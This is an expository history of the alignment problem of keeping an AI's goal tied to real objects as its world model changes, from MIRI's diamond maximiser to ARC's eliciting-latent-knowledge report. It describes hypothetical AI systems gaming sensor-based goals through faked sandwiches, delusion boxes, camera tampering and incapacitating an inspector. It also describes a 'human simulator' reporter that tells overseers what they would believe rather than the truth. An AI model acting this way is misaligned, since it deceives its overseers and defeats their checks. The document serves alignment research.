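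It also isn't clear that this is the right answer. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight neutrons. It forms the same chemical bonds, but it is heavier and radioactive, so a diamond made of it would slowly turn into nitrogen. Yudkowsky's definition settles the question by allowing any number of neutrons. The programmers of 1900 couldn't have written that clause, because they hadn't heard of neutrons, and their goal of "carbon atoms bonded to four others" doesn't imply an answer.

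With carbon the choice seems arbitrary, and few people would mind the outcome. Arbital's other example is the chimpanzee. Someone who has only met humans and rocks can easily sort the world into persons and non-persons. Then they learn that minds depend on brains, and that brains have parts. A chimpanzee has many of the same parts, but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Even if all the facts about chimpanzee brains were known and undisputed, people would still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Any rule that redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities will settle that question, perhaps without anyone noticing, even if whoever wrote the rule had never heard of a chimpanzee.

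So part of rebinding is a value judgement that physics and neuroscience cannot settle. Arbital suggests that researchers might separate out a more formal part of the problem. They could ask how an agent should rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only kind, and separately how it could recognise a borderline case and refer it to someone.

### Ways to find the carbon

AIXI's hypotheses are unreadable because they can contain anything. AIXI-atomic's are readable but can't describe the real world directly. It would help to have hypotheses that can explain any observations but have a format the utility function can inspect. Arbital calls starting probabilities over such hypotheses a transparent prior. Its example uses dynamic Bayesian networks, Bayes nets that extend over a series of time steps. These are very general, but they always consist of nodes and arrows, so one can look up what caused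 a given image. In a richer language, with objects and categories, diamond might be category number 803,844, and the utility function could at least locate the list of categories.

Unfortunately, a language that can describe any world can also describe a computer. If the environment has no natural description as a network, the best hypothesis may be a network that simulates some other program, which simulates the environment. We could then understand every node without finding one that has anything to do with carbon, which is the same problem as the giant atomic computer in a different format.

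Even if the model is readable, the program needs a way to find the diamond in it. One option is to search by structure, looking for a thing made of six parts of one type, six of another and six of a third, which is linked to four similar things in a tetrahedron. (The parts are electrons, protons and neutrons, but the program doesn't need their names.) Designers could rerun the search whenever the model changed, without knowing in advance which category it would find. This is a more detailed version of Hibbard's specifications. It works only if the model represents atoms and the designers guess well how it does so. If the model stores a diamond as a single object with a weight and a hardness, the search finds nothing. A search for exactly six neutrons would also exclude carbon-14, so the designers would still be making a value judgement about whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

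Another option is to collect pictures of diamonds and define diamond as whatever causes them. But a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the light that bounced off the stone, the stone, the geological pressure that formed it and the laws of physics. The tutorial suggests that several well-chosen sets of labelled pictures might narrow this down. For instance, pictures of laboratory-grown diamonds would rule out geological pressure. The definition would also have to exclude every other white sparkly thing, even when a very capable agent was looking for the easiest way to satisfy it.

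Arbital adds a stranger worry, which it credits to Paul Christiano. Suppose the agent can reason about superintelligences far away. One of them could commit to running many simulations of the agent and showing each one pictures of diamonds. The agent couldn't tell whether it was one of the simulations, so the most probable cause of its pictures would be whatever the superintelligence had chosen.

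If several things in the model fit the description, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant. Arbital prefers this to having the agent average over the candidates, especially when different candidates call for different plans. But the agent must first identify the programmers in its model. If its goal describes them as made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can no longer identify them or the diamonds. The tutorial gives this as a reason to treat the whole problem as critical, because a mistake here could disable the mechanism meant to correct mistakes. Defining the programmers as the source of certain messages doesn't obviously help, since that ties the goal to the agent's inputs again.

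The approach these authors returned to most often starts from how people think. An engineer uses the idea of a wing to work out lift and the idea of an atom to work out corrosion, and knows that wings are made of atoms without modelling a wing atom by atom. Any agent with limited computing power would need a similar multi-level model. Such an agent might start with a concept of hard, sparkly stuff and later learn that the stuff consists of carbon atoms bonded to four others. If it then discovered nuclei, the concept of hard, sparkly stuff would not change, and the model itself might indicate which lower-level description to connect it to. The designers could define the goal using the higher-level concept and tell the agent to care about whatever the hard, sparkly stuff turns out to be.

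Soares and Fallenstein made this a separate problem in their agenda, asking how an agent could build multi-level models from sense data in a way that allows ontology identification. Nobody had a theory of how to assign and update probabilities across several levels at once, even for an agent with infinite computing power. According to the Arbital tutorial, a good account of just two levels would be major progress. The tutorial also suggested keeping some of this research unpublished, because it would help people build more capable AI as well as safer AI.

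Programmers could also avoid the problem by building a less ambitious AI. If it runs on fixed algorithms and stores its knowledge in a known, unchanging format, they only have to find its representation of carbon once. If these changed slowly enough, programmers might also be able to track the changes by hand. Arbital therefore counts ontology identification among the problems that people are more likely to avoid in practice.

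### Learning the goal from labelled examples

Some readers thought the effort to specify carbon was misdirected. Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's page, doubted that the diamond problem was much easier than the one people really care about. A commenter on the Arbital article went further and called the problem an artefact of the example. Because diamond is so easy to define, the commenter argued, people are tempted to write down a model of the world and mark the diamond in it. That approach is clearly a dead end for real goals, and nearly as clearly for diamond. A system that learns from experience what a programmer is could use the same learning process to work out what a programmer is under the new physics. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about the real world was a genuine problem, but found this a very strange way to describe it.

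*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system that learns its goal. Programmers show it possible outcomes, each labelled with the amount of diamond in it, and it learns to rate new outcomes. To make the labels usable, they write a tool that locates atoms in the system's first world model. When the system moves to a nuclear model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool finds no carbon. Every outcome in the most probable hypothesis then gets the same rating, so the system acts on the tiny remaining chance that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere. Learning the goal doesn't prevent AIXI-atomic's failure, because the labels still depend on a hand-written link to one particular model.

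Soares suggests something close to the commenter's idea. The system might infer what the labels refer to with the same methods it uses to infer a world model from its sense data, and go back over the labelled data whenever it finds a better model. He calls this promising but says that even coming close to formalising it would take new ideas. Labels attached to camera recordings would still be usable after the system changed its model of physics, but the system would still have to decide which of a picture's causes the programmers meant.

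Labelled data can also leave out things that the programmers consider too obvious to mention. Soares imagines a training set in which happy people get high ratings and suffering people get low ones. A system could fit this data with a simple rule that values human-shaped things that look happy, but cheap animatronic dolls would satisfy that rule. The system should therefore notice what its data doesn't cover and ask. But it might spend weeks asking about irrelevant details such as wind patterns and elevation, and the programmers might lose interest long before it asks whether the people need brains.

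### Is it one problem?

In a 2016 philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu argued that the term "ontology identification" covers several problems of very different difficulty. Some arise when a model becomes more or less detailed, which he calls a change of granularity. Others arise when the level of detail stays the same but the context changes.

| Problem | Example | What the agent would need |
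|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Heat turns out to be the motion of molecules | A "bridge law" that links the old term to the new one |
| Multiple realisability | Many different patterns of brain activity are all pain | Further evidence, and often some grasp of the theory |
| Incommensurability | Einstein's "mass" replaces Newton's | An understanding of both theories |
| Environmental context | An agent that serves a city's economy learns how large the universe is | A way to tell whether the new context matters to the goal |
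| Social context | "Person" comes to include people whom it once excluded | Attention to how people talk and behave |

In the environmental cases, unlike in the diamond story, an agent can abandon its task even though no object has gone missing from its model. Driving someone to work helps a city's economy a little but makes no measurable difference to the cosmos, so an agent that started to measure its success on a cosmic scale might stop driving people to work. Pärnpuu proposes that the agent simulate its performance with the old context and the new one, and keep whichever serves the original goal better. He points out that this works only if the measure of success still applies after the change.

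His advice is to start with the easy cases. The diamond example gives some reason to doubt that the cases can be separated so neatly. Going from carbon atoms to nuclei with six protons looks like a simple reduction, but carbon-14 makes it a case of multiple realisability, and quantum fields may make it incommensurable. He accepts that most real cases are mixtures and leaves open whether anyone will find a unified solution. A bridge law also can't connect "carbon atom" to "nucleus with six protons" until someone has found both terms, and nobody has found either in AIXI's programs.

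Pärnpuu also reproduces Stuart Armstrong's ranking of ontological crises by danger, which gives some idea of how harmful a bad rebinding would be. Armstrong rates the danger as low if the crisis scrambles the goal so thoroughly that the agent can't affect it, and as highest if the crisis adds a lot of noise to the goal, because people would find that hard to detect.

Pärnpuu is ambivalent about neural networks in his thesis. In one place he prefers systems whose categories an outsider can locate, since otherwise nobody would understand why a system kept its goal when its model changed. But in his conclusion he allows that a network might solve the problem implicitly, with no separate part that represents diamond, and says its internal design would matter little if it were robust enough.

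### The missing formula

Nobody produced a formula for utility rebinding. Arbital had proposed approaching one through toy problems. In the first, an agent would learn a simple dynamic Bayesian network of its surroundings, and its goal would concern something it did not observe directly, such as the cause of the cause of what it observed. A program would have to find that object in whatever network the agent learned. In the next version, new information would change the network, and the agent would have to transfer its efforts smoothly to the corresponding object. Later versions would include surroundings in which several objects fit the goal equally well. Hibbard's three-variable example had already done something like the easiest of these, using a phrase that picked out the one unobserved variable. MIRI's revised agenda, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, repeated the two questions from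 2014 word for word.

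## 2015 to 2021: the question is restated for systems that learn

In its two questions, MIRI assumed that someone had already stated the goal in some ontology. In 2015, MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor sketched an agent that would learn its goal by watching a person act. She expected her models to be wrong, but wanted them to be concrete enough to criticize.

Taylor defined an ontology much as de Blanc had described his models. It consists of a set of states, the effects of actions, the resulting observations and the probabilities for the starting state. Her example is a vacuum cleaner on a row of ten squares. The state records where the machine is and which squares are clean. Sucking cleans the current square 90% of the time, and the machine can see only the square it is on. The utility function counts the clean squares at each step and gives each step 1% less weight than the one before.

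The AI sees a record of what the person did and observed, such as "suck, clean, right, dirty", and has to infer what the person wants. Taylor first proposed that the AI infer the person's ontology along with their utility function $U_H$. She also considered having the AI assume that people plan using the AI's own world model. This fails when someone miscalculates because they don't know quantum physics. The AI must conclude either that they wanted the wrong result or that they made a mistake. Taylor kept to her first proposal because a good account of such mistakes would have to describe the person's ontology anyway.

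Once it has inferred both, the AI could look for plans that turn out well according to the person's model. But if a plan relies on nanotechnology and the person's model doesn't include any, the model will predict that the plan does very little. To use its own better predictions, the AI needs a map $\phi$ from histories in its model to histories in the person's, which gives

$$U_{AI}(\omega) = E[\,U_H(\phi(\omega))\,].$$

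This is de Blanc's construction, with the person's model in place of the agent's old one. Taylor was pessimistic about it because the agent searches for the history with the highest utility. Suppose $\phi$ mistakes one terrible history in a million for a wonderful one. A search through a billion histories would find about a thousand of these, and could easily choose one. The map would also have to handle concepts like a person's autonomy, which is much harder to recognise than diamond. And many combinations of ontology, utility function and typical mistakes would explain the same behaviour equally well.

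A commenter replied that the whole problem might be avoidable. All the ways he knew of getting around the difficulty of inferring people's goals described everything in terms of human behaviour, and they would also get around ontology identification. An AI that does what a person would do never needs $\phi$. The commenter acknowledged that imitation works well only if people can develop world models and plans as good as the AI's. Taylor became more interested in such approaches, but still thought that a few researchers might produce useful models of something like diamond maximisation within a few years.

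The same commenter suggested treating the difficulty as a problem of transfer to a new domain, and Taylor agreed. A system that learns a concept in familiar situations may not apply it as people would in unfamiliar ones. Framed this way, the problem arises for any system that learns from examples, even if nobody can write down its ontology.

### Getting a sandwich into the room

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), asked how to train a system to pursue a goal about its environment when all its training data comes through sensors. They called this the problem of generalizable environmental goals. In their example, a system is trained to put food in a room, using signals from a camera, a scale, and a button that a person presses when there is food. A fake sandwich of the right weight could produce the same signals from all three as a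 real one, so the training data wouldn't distinguish them. More elaborate sensors would help for a while, but probably not against a very capable system.

They assumed that the system had already learned a world model with a very large number of possible states. To find one state $G$ in which there certainly is a sandwich, a person puts one in the room while the system watches, and the designers record which state the system thinks the world is in. The system also learns a function $\phi$ that summarises each state as a short list of numbers (it has nothing to do with the $\phi$ above). The utility of a state $S$ depends on how close its summary is to that of $G$:

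$$U(S) = -\lVert \phi(S) - \phi(G) \rVert^2.$$

This approach depends on what information $\phi$ keeps. Taylor and Yudkowsky's group suggested choosing $\phi$ so that the summary is good for predicting future observations. Let $A$ be a state with a real sandwich and $B$ a state with a photograph in front of the camera and a rock on the scale. The two look the same now, but moving the camera would reveal the photograph. Their summaries should therefore differ, and $A$ should get the higher utility.

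In a third state, $C$, the system has plugged its sensors into a delusion box that will show it a sandwich whatever it does next. No future observation distinguishes $C$ from $A$, so a $\phi$ chosen only for prediction may give them the same summary. The proposed remedy relies on the state just before the system entered the box, when it could still have turned back and seen an empty table. The summary of that earlier state should therefore be far from $\phi(A)$. If designers also require the summary to change only slowly, $\phi(C)$ must be far from $\phi(A)$ too. For example, if the earlier summary is 10 units from $\phi(A)$ and one step can move it by at most 1, then $\phi(C)$ is at least 9 units away.

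The argument's guarantee weakens with every step and provides no assurance after ten, so a system that gradually replaced its view of the room might get around it. Taylor and colleagues presented the idea as worth exploring and said it still needed a formal statement and experiments.

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers the more direct approach of training a classifier to recognise success, such as a finished bridge. Designers can add faked videos of bridge-building to the training data as examples of failure, but they have to anticipate each kind of fake.

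### Learning the label instead of the strawberry

A goal about the environment can still be the wrong goal. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the AI's task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects on the pedestal, and a second presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. The label therefore depends on a chain of causes that runs from the farm that grew the strawberry, through its placement on the pedestal and the second person's recognising it, to the button press. The designers want the goal to be about the strawberry, but "the button goes down" is also a fact about the environment, and it fits the labels better.

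The concept of whatever makes the button go down fits the labels better than the concept of a strawberry does, because people make mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and in ten of them the second person labels a scarf as a strawberry because she has slipped on a banana peel. A perfect concept of a strawberry matches 990 labels, while the button concept matches all 1,000. So a learner that understands enough about how the labels are produced will do best by learning the button concept. A less capable learner might understand strawberries but not people, and then the problem would appear only later, when it learned how the labels came about.

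Experiments would not correct the error either. If the AI makes a convincing plastic strawberry to test whether it counts, the person presses the button, and if the AI presses the button itself, it gets a positive label without any fruit. So if the AI asks its users which interpretation they meant, as Arbital again suggests, it has to describe the candidates instead of trying them out. Another option is a conservative learner that stays close to the training examples, even buying the same brand from the same supermarket.

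Designers might also forbid the learner from using its model of the person or the button to explain the labels. But then the most accurate concept of a strawberry might be so elaborate that it amounts to a model of what fools the person. A limit on the concept's complexity could prevent this, and Arbital describes the problem as difficult but not hopeless. Arbital does not have a learning algorithm that reliably picks out the intended link in the chain. It proposes testing candidates in a toy world where the labeller makes regular mistakes and the learner can press the button.

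### Caring about things in one's own model

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth attributed the difficulty to what people value. He modelled a person as an ideal reasoner whose world model is a Bayes net. Most of the net's nodes are latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Utility is a function of the true values of those variables, not the person's estimates of them, since people want others to be happy and not merely to look happy.

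Someone might never learn the true values. Wentworth imagines paying to have his name engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft that leaves the solar system. If the engraver left the name off, he would never find out, but it would still matter to him. People even care about strangers they have never thought of. Wentworth explains this by comparing a world model to a computer program that can generate an endless list but computes only the entries somebody asks for.

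The pointers problem is to say which variables in the world, or in an AI's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. If the AI adopts the person's model, it inherits that model's bad predictions. If it uses a better model, that model may not contain the inputs to the person's utility function. Asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds doesn't help much. They might miss a genocide in the pictures of one world and rank it above another where mass graves made the news. The AI could then learn that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

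Wentworth's example of a variable with no counterpart is the happiness of ghosts. He asks what an AI should do if someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are none. One reader saw no difficulty, since people can want ghosts to be happy if there are any, and that wish requires nothing of the AI if there aren't. Demski tried to strengthen the example by imagining a society whose reasons for honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives are all about keeping ancestral ghosts happy. On learning that there are no ghosts, its members might give up those values, keep them for other reasons, or reinterpret the ancestors' happiness as something more abstract. They might not trust their first reaction. Another reader replied that few real values depend so heavily on one belief, and that someone who stopped believing in ghosts would still protect their family.

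The first reader seems right about the simple case of ghosts. The believer's own model can represent worlds without ghosts, so the utility function can still rank them. Demski's other example, depression, is harder to dismiss. People talk about depression as a single condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might model each of these problems and the links between them without any variable for depression. Unlike ghosts, the problems exist, but the AI still has to work out what would count as less depression.

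Demski suggested that the AI should use whichever models the person believes track depression well. For example, a patient may reasonably trust a distinguished psychiatrist over themselves to judge how depressed they are. This lets the AI know more than the person does, but it works only if people can tell a reliable expert from one who is merely convincing.

A reviewer considered the question important but not very new, since de Blanc had asked almost the same thing about one agent changing its model. The reviewer proposed that people have a fixed but loose ontology, and that every detailed hypothesis they consider comes with its own map back to it, so the utility function would apply to all of the hypotheses. The proposal leaves open where the map would come from when the hypothesis is a model the AI has learned. Wentworth later studied whether different learners tend to form the same concepts.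 If they do, a correspondence would be easier to find.

### When a concept comes apart

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, looked for a method that wouldn't need a perfect model at any stage. He uses the term *model splintering* for cases where the features that a goal depends on break down as the model changes. *Concept extrapolation* is the task of extending the goal to the changed model. He explains both in an AXRP podcast interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*.

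In his formalism, a model consists of features and a probability distribution over their values. For example, the ideal gas laws relate pressure, volume and temperature. A finer model describes moving atoms, and one can translate its predictions back into pressures and temperatures and compare them with the old laws. If they agree exactly, the new model only adds detail. If different gases turn out to behave differently, the old model was also partly wrong, and a goal that relied on it may need revising. For AIXI, this discovery would be an ordinary update, because AIXI only changes the weights of programs.

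Armstrong also applied the idea to image classifiers. In one task, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". These training images don't determine whether the system's goal is to classify the faces or the words. Once the system encounters a smiling face marked "sad", it should produce both candidates instead of keeping only one. Unlabelled images are enough to show which features can vary independently. They also keep the number of candidates manageable. A picture of one zero above another contains hundreds of features, including every curve of each digit, but if the new images only ever mix whole digits, only the top digit and the bottom digit matter as candidates.

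The system still has to choose between its candidates. Armstrong is fairly hopeful about a case raised as a concern on Arbital. If an AI gets its reward from videos of happy people, the hypothesis that it should produce such videos will always fit best. But he believes that the hypothesis about actual happy people is also quite simple for an AI with a good world model, and that designers could rule out the video hypothesis and take the next best. He said on AXRP that he had not proved this. His formalism doesn't show whether he is right, since it covers toy cases where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. Some concepts also have more than one reasonable successor. For example, "hot" led both to the physicist's temperature and to the study of how heat feels.

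One reader thought Armstrong was combining two different problems. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs may learn to sort animals by colour and then misclassify a white cat, even though its model hasn't changed. That failure comes from an input unlike the training data, whereas in an ontological crisis the system revises its own model. Armstrong replied that the same remedies might work for both.

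### Answering honestly or predicting the human answer

By 2021 Christiano was studying systems designed only to answer questions. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he reports that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expected capable models to generalise towards honestly reporting their beliefs, while many alignment researchers were very sceptical. He wanted to find the simplest case in which honest reporting seemed hard to achieve.

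In one case, a model is given a few days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. People supply the training answers after seeing the later footage. The intended model answers by translating its world model into natural language. What Christiano calls the instrumental model instead predicts what the people would answer. If someone is blackmailing Alice and the people don't notice, the instrumental model's answers leave out the blackmail. The instrumental model also fits the data better wherever people make mistakes, just as the button fits better than the strawberry.

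It may be simpler too. Christiano supposes that the world model takes $N$ bits to specify, with $N$ around a trillion. It already includes people, so predicting their answers might take only 1,000 more bits, whereas the rules for translating into natural language might take 10,000. He proposed a training method to close the gap. It would first specify half of the world model and both ways of answering, then fill in the rest, including how people behave, on the condition that the two ways agree on a set of reliable answers. So few ways of filling in the rest would meet this condition that it might save 10,000 bits, for a total of

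$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\right) + \left(\tfrac{N}{2} - 10{,}000\right) = N + 1{,}000.$$

That only matches the rival, so he added a second stage with questions that people usually get wrong. He called the assumptions behind the full method somewhat heroic. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written after work with Christiano, identifies many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

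Christiano then described a bad answerer that doesn't need a predictive model of people at all. This is the direct forerunner of the ELK report. A person's world model has states $s$ with probabilities $P$, and the AI's has states $s'$ with probabilities $P'$. The two share only the observations $\omega$, such as a video. An ideal map $c$ takes each of the AI's states to the matching human one. The answers to a question $q$ are then

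$$\text{intended: } \mathrm{Answer}\big(q,\, c(P'(s' \mid \omega))\big), \qquad \text{human: } \mathrm{Answer}\big(q,\, P(s \mid \omega)\big).$$

The intended answer starts from what the AI infers and translates it. The human answer is what an ideal reasoner with the human model would conclude from the same video. (The ELK report calls systems that give these answers the direct translator and the human simulator.)

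In the earlier Bayes net with the diamond, the robber and the camera, the human model puts the probability of robbery at about 5% when the image shows a diamond. If the video also contains a faint flicker that is noise in the human model but a sign of tampering in the AI's model, the intended answer is that the diamond is gone, while the human answer is that it is probably still there. The two answers agree on ordinary videos, so training on those wouldn't separate them, and the human answer may be simpler because it doesn't require $c$. Christiano thought this plausible but was not very confident in the argument.

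He was less worried about things that have no place in the human model. An AI's plan might involve tiny machines that people have no concept of, and $c$ would leave them out. But the machines matter to people only through effects that people can understand. If they nudge people's brains towards choosing to make paperclips, each nudge may look like random noise, but an AI that understands the plan could report that the noise favours paperclips. On this view, which he held tentatively, the problem he still had to solve was corrupted observations, whereas earlier work on ontology identification had mostly dealt with translating unfamiliar concepts.

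One possible way to find $c$ is to require that turning the camera slightly in the AI's model and then translating the result give the same outcome as translating first and then turning the camera, and likewise for other changes. De Blanc had imposed a similar condition on his map. A state with a real cat in the room resembles states with the cat somewhere else, while a state with a hacked camera resembles other hacks, including ones that a person would notice. The intended map preserves these similarities, but the human answer maps a perfect hack to a real cat and a slightly worse one to a hack. Applying the condition requires first knowing what "turn the camera" means inside the AI's model, and Christiano saw no way to learn this without going back through the observations.

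He also considered having AI helpers gather so much evidence that imitating a person's conclusions would become harder than translating. But if a helper builds a sensor that people don't understand, they need the helper to tell them honestly what the sensor's readings mean.

The competing answers, the argument from simplicity and the corrupted camera all reappear in the ELK report. The 2021 post still assumes the AI's world model has a defined set of states and a rule for what each state looks like. The ELK report starts instead with a network trained to predict video, and nobody has a list of that network's states.

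## December 2021: asking a trained predictor what it knows

Christiano and colleagues wrote their report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Latent knowledge means the facts that a trained model relies on but that don't appear in its output. The report keeps the diamond from earlier work but gives the AI an easier job, which is to protect one diamond from thieves rather than make diamonds. The diamond's owners want a truthful answer about whether it is still there.

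### The SmartVault

The diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so they build an AI to do it.

The AI's main component is a predictor, which takes recent camera video and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video it expects if the vault carries them out. People can't follow most of the sequences, but they can watch the predicted video and judge whether it ends well. The owners train a second model to imitate these judgements. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

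This is again a goal about observations. The search may find a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that lets a thief take it while the camera shows an old picture. The predicted video looks fine in both cases, so either plan gets a high rating.

The owners could install more cameras, or send someone to look at the pedestal and write a report. Christiano and colleagues thought these precautions sensible but didn't want to rely on them. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself. The owners would also have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They could refuse to use any plan they don't understand, but someone will probably use such plans anyway if they work much better than simple ones.

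The predictor is a better source of information. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. It could hardly do this without representing the tampering somewhere in its activations, because otherwise it would have forecast an empty pedestal. If the owners could ask the predictor whether the diamond will still be there and get a truthful "no", they could reject the plan without knowing how the tampering worked.

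### Two reporters with the same training score

The owners put such questions to the predictor through a reporter, an extra part of the network that takes the predictor's activations and a question and outputs an answer. The simplest way to train the reporter is on questions that people can answer. During training, a weak AI operates the vault, so people can easily follow its plans and spot its attempts at tampering. They watch the footage and answer questions about it, and gradient descent adjusts the reporter to match their answers. The owners hope that the reporter's answers will still be true when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow. This is reasonable, since the predictor's activations already represent what is happening and the reporter only needs to put it into words.

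To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues used their simplified predictor, the Bayes net. It infers all the other nodes, including the second part of the video, from the first part and the planned actions. The people who label the data have a different Bayes net in their heads. They see both parts of the video and the actions, infer the rest, and answer using whichever of their own nodes the question is about.

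The owners want the reporter to be the *direct translator*, which computes the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. For example, the human net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches these points until it finds the diamond, then sets the human node to the matching location.

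The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, from the predictor's net. It uses the human net to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. Christiano had already described this bad answerer in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*.

An invented example shows how training would score the two reporters. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes correctly. Both reporters match every label. Now suppose that in one scene a reflection hides the diamond, and the labeller writes "gone" although it is still there. The human simulator makes the same mistake from the same footage, while the direct translator answers "there" and is marked wrong. After training, a thief puts up a screen showing a perfect picture of the diamond, then takes the diamond.

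| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 correct labels | 0 errors | 0 errors |
| The same scenes with one wrong label | 1 error | 0 errors |
| The fake screen | "Gone" (true) | "There" (false) |

Adding the fake screen to the training data wouldn't help, because a person who saw only the footage would label that example "there", and that label would again count against the direct translator.

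The wrong label favours the simulator only because the mistake can be predicted from the footage. If the labeller had hit the wrong key by accident, neither reporter would have reproduced the error. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of the table's first two rows. They represent training as a Bayes net with extra nodes for the agent's answer and its reward, and they call an answer honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator.

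The second result applies to training methods that don't favour one agent over another when both do equally well. Gradient descent tends to find some solutions rather than others, so the theorem doesn't rule out a method that reliably favours honest ones. But it does show that correct answers alone can't guarantee honesty.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside, although Yudkowsky had treated them as central in his strawberry example. They expected ordinary care to reduce labelling mistakes substantially. Designers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, or train an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be wrong. They could also look for the few examples that have an unusually large effect on the reporter, and relabel those more carefully. The error rate they need depends on how much data they use. With 10,000 labels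 and one mistake per 100,000, the chance of having no mistakes is about 90%. With a billion labels, they would need an error rate of around one in a billion. Training could tolerate a few mistakes if it already slightly favoured the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues worked on that preference first, because it was missing even when all the labels were correct.

### Builder and breaker

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes its research method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a world in which it might fail. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker then describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or ask for more detail. If the story holds up, the builder needs a new strategy; otherwise,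 the breaker needs a new story. In the first round, the builder proposed training the reporter on easy questions, and the breaker successfully countered that this could produce a human simulator.

The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely. Real networks are messier than a Bayes net, but a network might sometimes reason like one, and Christiano and colleagues saw no reason why a sound strategy should fail in those cases. They also doubted that a messier network would be easier to train to be honest. They excluded some stories, such as a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana" to everything, because ordinary methods of discouraging needless complexity should prevent that.

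The report also gives an example precise enough to write as code. The world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. People observe only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain the changing counts with a few kinds of object, one of which has size 5 and moves diagonally. The predictor models the individual cells. The direct translator computes whether such an object is at a certain place by adding up the probability of every history in which the right pattern of cells is there. The human simulator reduces the histories to counts and works out which objects a person would infer from them.

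Christiano and colleagues wanted a strategy that works in the worst case because they feared that a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another. They also thought the worst case might be easier to study. A researcher can reject a strategy on paper faster than they can program one, and the models of 2021 were too weak to show some of the failures that worried the researchers.

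Many machine-learning researchers Christiano and colleagues spoke to were sceptical of theoretical work like this because it gets so little feedback from reality. The game provides some feedback, since a proposal can be refuted by a specific story in which it fails. But it doesn't show how often real training would produce a human simulator, and that could be almost never. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that simple training might be enough. They also described another hope, that people could get by with weaker AI systems whose work they can check, and use those to find a better solution. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change their whole picture of the problem, though his co-authors had different views.

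### What would count as a solution

A solution has to modify both the original network and its training. The modified network must take about as long to run as the original, do its original job about as well, and need a similar amount of computation to train. When someone asks it a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer. The limits on running time and training computation matter because developers might otherwise choose a system that needs less of them but doesn't answer questions honestly.

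The report doesn't define knowledge. It lists signs that together make a strong case that a network knew better, and leaves the verdict to human judgement. For the diamond, they are roughly these:

- The question is about something in the world, its meaning is clear, and the two answers are very different.
- People roughly understand how the diamond's whereabouts affect what they see.
- The network can predict how people use the relevant words, including when they discuss hypothetical cases.
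- Some feature of its computation reliably tracks where the diamond is, and the network predicts better because of it.
- In the case at hand, that feature leads to a forecast that is much more accurate than it would have been if the other answer were true.

Suppose the thief's screen will tear an hour later and the predictor forecasts the tear. That forecast would be wrong if the diamond were still there with no screen in front of it, so the last sign is clearly present. The sign is less clear if the screen never tears, because the camera shows the same picture whether the diamond is there or not. In that case the sign fits a question about the screen better, because with the diamond gone, the forecast would have been wrong if nobody had put up a screen. Christiano and colleagues say that none of the signs is strictly necessary. They expected to need a better account only once someone had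 a strategy whose failures were debatable, and in 2021 every known strategy failed in ways they considered obvious.

They also restricted themselves to "narrow" elicitation, which covers straightforward questions with unambiguous answers. It doesn't require a network to explain concepts that people lack or to settle borderline cases. If the AI makes a strawberry from scratch, for example, they don't expect it to decide whether the result is really a strawberry, only to report that it was made this way rather than picked from a plant.

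In another of their examples, a man called Bob has tiny machines in his brain. When someone asks him for a random number, the machines make him say "7". "He picked it at random" is an acceptable explanation, since people have no better one for such choices anyway. But if someone asks him for the capital of France and a machine makes him say "Paris", the explanation "he learned it at school" would be plainly false, because people understand enough about memory for that explanation to make a claim about Bob's brain.

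Christiano and colleagues thought even this might be enough to make powerful AI safe if the AI's main job was to keep people safe while they worked out what they wanted. Someone can judge whether a possible version of themselves tomorrow has eaten, is unhurt and would make good decisions, and can leave harder questions to that future self. That future self can then do the same for the next day, and so on.

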